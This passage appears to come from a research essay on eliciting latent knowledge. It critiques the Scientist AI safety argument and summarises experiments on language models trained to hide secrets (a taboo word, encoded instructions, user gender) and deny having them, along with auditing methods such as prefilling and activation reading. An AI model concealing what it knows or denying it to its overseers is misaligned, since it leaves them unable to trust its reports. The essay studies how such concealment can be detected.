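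Coherence alone doesn't determine which answer is right, so the choice has to depend on the data. Bengio and colleagues expect the data to favour the truth because one fact can explain many separate reports. For example, the diamond being in the vault would explain the guard's note, the footage and the insurer's inspection. A latent statement with a distorted meaning should fit some of the evidence badly and need extra assumptions. They present this as an assumption for experiments to test. Krestnikov's results suggest it could fail when one simple mistake explains all the reports equally well, as a successful fake would.

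Their safety argument has a similar difficulty. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if dangerous ones are rare at every level of training error and training does not favour them. But a single rule is enough to make a human simulator underestimate harm wherever people would be fooled, so it may be much more common than a predictor whose many separate errors happen to fit together.

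Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. A defender of Scientist AI can answer that the theorem requires a training method that does not favour one capable agent over another, whereas exactly one predictor minimises Bengio and colleagues' objective. This is a good answer for ideal training, but with limited computing power, two predictors could reach similar training error and still disagree about the vault.

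Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The explainer can reveal only what it can put into words, and the network might contain beliefs that no statement expresses. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The difference between withholding and lying can be small for the owner. If the system gives an honest 0.60 for "present", the owner will not learn that almost all the remaining probability involves a tampered camera unless they also ask about the camera.

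The design is also still a set of requirements. Bengio and colleagues do not give an algorithm for separating facts from claims, and they intend to train the predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. Tests on today's models therefore provide little evidence about whether the design would work.

### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can't usually check whether they have found everything a model knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, got round this by planting the knowledge themselves. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information and deny having it:

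- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The side-constraint model follows an instruction that arrives in an encoded form, but will not reveal what the instruction is.
- The user-gender model gives advice that suits either a woman or a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective was prefilling, where the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. When the prompts asked directly for the secret, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with these methods on the side-constraint and user-gender models. They worked less well on the Taboo model, whose training had strongly suppressed the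 secret English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

Methods that read the model's activations also helped the auditor in most settings, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret appears in its activations on only some runs. Prefilling recovered the secret from the same models, so they had stored it all along. Its absence from some runs is therefore not a credence gap, though it resembles one because whether the information is active depends on what the model is doing. An auditor who finds no secret in the activations during a refusal should not conclude that the model has none.

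The auditor had an advantage over the vault's owner, because Cywiński and colleagues told it what kind of secret to look for. For the user's gender, it only had to choose between two options. The auditor was therefore given the partition, while the owner may not know to ask about the camera. The secrets also came from a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

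Models like these would be a good test for the comparison of sums, which was not among the techniques they tried. Suppose the user-gender model puts the chance that the user is a woman at 0.50. In separate conversations, it gives a 0.80 chance that the user will wear a dress to a wedding if she is a woman and 0.02 if he is a man. The overall chance of a dress should then be 0.41. If the model answers 0.78 when asked directly about the dress, that implies a 97% chance that the user is a woman, which contradicts the 0.50 it stated. A model that concealed its estimate more consistently would answer 0.41 and pass, but its advice about what to wear might still reveal the estimate.
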